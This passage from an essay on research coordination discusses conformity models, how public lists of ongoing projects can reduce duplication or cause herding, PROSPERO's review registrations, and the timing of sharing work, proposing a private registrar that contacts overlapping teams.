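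In the models in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), pressure to fit in can lead many scientists to choose the same option as their colleagues, even when they correctly believe the other is better. They then produce no evidence that might persuade anyone else.

None of these models was fitted to a real field, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. Zollman's conditions resemble those of interpretability research in 2024, a small field that often relied on noisy tests, but they describe a large medical trial poorly.

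### Avoiding duplication without starting a herd

Researchers who see a project on a public list of current work may avoid it because it is taken, or join it because capable people have chosen it. Suppose ten teams choose at random among 20 equally good projects without knowing one another's plans. On average they cover about eight. If they choose in turn from a public list and all avoid projects that others have taken, they cover ten. But if three of them join listed projects instead, the ten teams cover only seven, fewer than they would with no list.

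What the list contains can influence whether people join a crowded topic or look for a different one. Showing how many people have chosen each topic encourages herding, as it did among Chupilkin's AI agents. A precise description of each team's question makes it easier to find a different one, and a record of failed attempts helps people avoid repeating them without drawing everyone to the same topic. PROSPERO's experience suggests that a description alone is not enough, since many authors saw a similar review and continued anyway. Requiring authors to give a public reason for each repeat would at least make them compare the two reviews.

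When teams share their work may also matter. The contest group that shared after a week of secrecy tried almost as many approaches as the fully secret group and achieved a higher best score. A research field could imitate this by keeping registered plans private at first and having a registrar contact only the teams whose projects overlap. Those teams could then combine their work, divide it or agree to replicate each other's, and nobody else would learn which topics were popular. The registrar would need enough expertise to recognise an overlap, and competing teams would have to trust that person with their plans.
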